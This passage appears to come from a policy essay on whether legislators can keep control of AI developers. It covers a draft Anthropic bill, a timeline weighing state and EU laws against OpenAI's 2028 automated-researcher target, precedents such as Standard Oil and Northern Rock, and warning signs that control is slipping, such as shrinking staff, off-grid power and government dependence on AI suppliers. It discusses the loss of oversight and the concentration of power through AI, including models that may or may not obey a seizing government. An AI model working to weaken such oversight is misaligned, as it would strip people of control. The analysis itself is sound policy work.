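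Congress could also give up some of its control over AI developers by passing a weak law. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would also have to be imminent and very large. Wiblin says that each order would expire after 45 days and that the draft would cancel most of the main state laws on AI safety. The draft is early and may change a great deal, and it would also require outside evaluation and protect whistleblowers. But if it passed as written, outsiders would lose some of their current means of control even if AI had not replaced anyone.

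### The law's timetable and the forecasts

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some expert forecasts put general AI about two decades later.

| Date | What begins, or what people expect |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
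| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect, and the new Congress meets |
| 2028 | Illinois begins to require yearly audits |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
| January 2029 | Trump leaves office |
| 2047 | Median forecast of AI researchers for AI that can do all human tasks |
| 2050 | Median forecast of an expert panel for artificial general intelligence |

If OpenAI meets its target, New York's law will have been in force for only 14 months, and Illinois may not have received any audits. A new law would have to be passed quickly to take effect before OpenAI's target date. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. At that pace, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two months before the target date. The European Union needed about five years and three months from proposing the AI Act to being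 able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. A law proposed in January 2027 that took as long would be enforceable in April 2032, four years after OpenAI's target date but 18 years before 2050.

Both forecasts are weak guides. A company has reason to announce an ambitious target because it attracts staff and investors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the 2050 figure. That figure assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, and requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. The 2047 figure comes from a survey, cited by 80,000 Hours, in which the same researchers gave a median of 2116 for AI that could do all human occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks,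 so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question matters almost as much as what the researchers know.

OpenAI and the panel could both be right, because they are predicting different things. AI might do most AI research in 2028 and still be unable to replace lawyers or civil servants until 2050. Researchers would then lose much of their power over developers about twenty years before voters lost their economic importance to governments. On that timeline, whistleblower laws and evaluators' access to companies would be urgent, but legislators would have plenty of time to decide how to tax an automated economy. If the slower forecasts are also right about research, legislators can wait for better evidence on nearly everything.

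### The case against a closing window

States have broken up or taken over powerful companies before. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining for decades. In February 2008 Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock within a week of announcing the decision. An AI company could be richer than either and still be subject to state control, because police could enter its offices.

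These precedents show that governments can win, but not that they will win in time. The case against Standard Oil took more than four years, and the break-up of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took nine. The British government nationalised Northern Rock quickly because the bank already depended on emergency loans from the Bank of England. A government that depended on an AI company would be in the opposite position.

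Automation could also make nationalisation easier. When Iran took over its British-run oil industry in 1951, foreign technicians left and production collapsed. A government that seized a data centre where AI models did the research would get the workforce too, provided that the models obeyed it. The government would then hold the power that critics do not want Altman or Amodei to have.

A second reason for doubt is that regulators learn. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-July the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet models, based on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The EU's AI Office is already on its second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. But regulators usually learn from accidents, which works only if the accidents are small enough to recover from. They also have to learn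 faster than AI changes. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, a regulator who takes a year to understand a model falls behind by what used to be two years of progress.

Public anger has grown along with the technology, so politicians may become more willing to act as AI gets stronger. Shortly before the midterms, the House voted 417 to 3 to make technology companies pay for the new energy infrastructure their data centres need. A day later, one Democratic senator blocked the bill because he thought it too weak, and a Republican then blocked his alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. With public anger on that scale, voters seem unlikely to become powerless soon, but they get angry about things they notice, such as electricity bills. A company could quietly give its chief executive a better model than anyone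 else has without raising those bills. The next presidential election is eight months after OpenAI's target date.

The danger of haste is a better reason to wait. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent to pass a bill that would make developers install an emergency "kill switch". Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy answered that another study would mean more delay.

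Paul's worry has precedent. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used one section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise this. An emergency AI law could similarly give a president lasting powers that Congress never intended.

Waiting does not remove this danger, because legislators are most likely to pass a hasty law just after a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues note that Congress wrote its main whistleblower laws for finance after Enron's collapse and the 2008 financial crisis. The better answer to Paul is to move quickly on measures that give little power to anyone and are easy to repeal, such as whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. Broad emergency powers deserve slower debate and an expiry date. Someone who gives OpenAI's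 timetable only a one-in-ten chance could reasonably accept that plan, because the quick measures would do little harm if the timetable is wrong.

### Signs that a lever is failing

Anthropic now has to state in its annual reports how many people it employs. If that number fell by half while its models kept improving at the same rate, its staff would have much less power to restrain it. A more direct sign of this would be if most of a company's researchers walked out and its next model was not delayed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking a bill to make developers disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, according to Lau and colleagues. The disclosures would show outsiders how much of the research still needed people.

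From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblower reports made under SB 53. A year with several serious incidents and no reports would suggest that employees were afraid to speak or no longer knew enough to do so. Evaluators could publish how many months a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. If that gap grew from two months to nine, customers would probably matter less to the company than its own research.

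If developers got most of their electricity from plants that they owned and that had no connection to the grid, a utility could no longer cut them off, though officials could still send the police. Outsiders could probably see this change coming, because permits for large private power stations are usually public. A sign that courts were losing control would be a company missing a deadline in a court order without being penalized.

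The hardest failure to notice would be a government becoming unable to do without its AI supplier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could ask each department how long it would need to replace its main AI system, and then make a few of them try. A department could credibly threaten to leave its supplier if switching took a month, but not if it took three years, even if its contract allowed it to leave.
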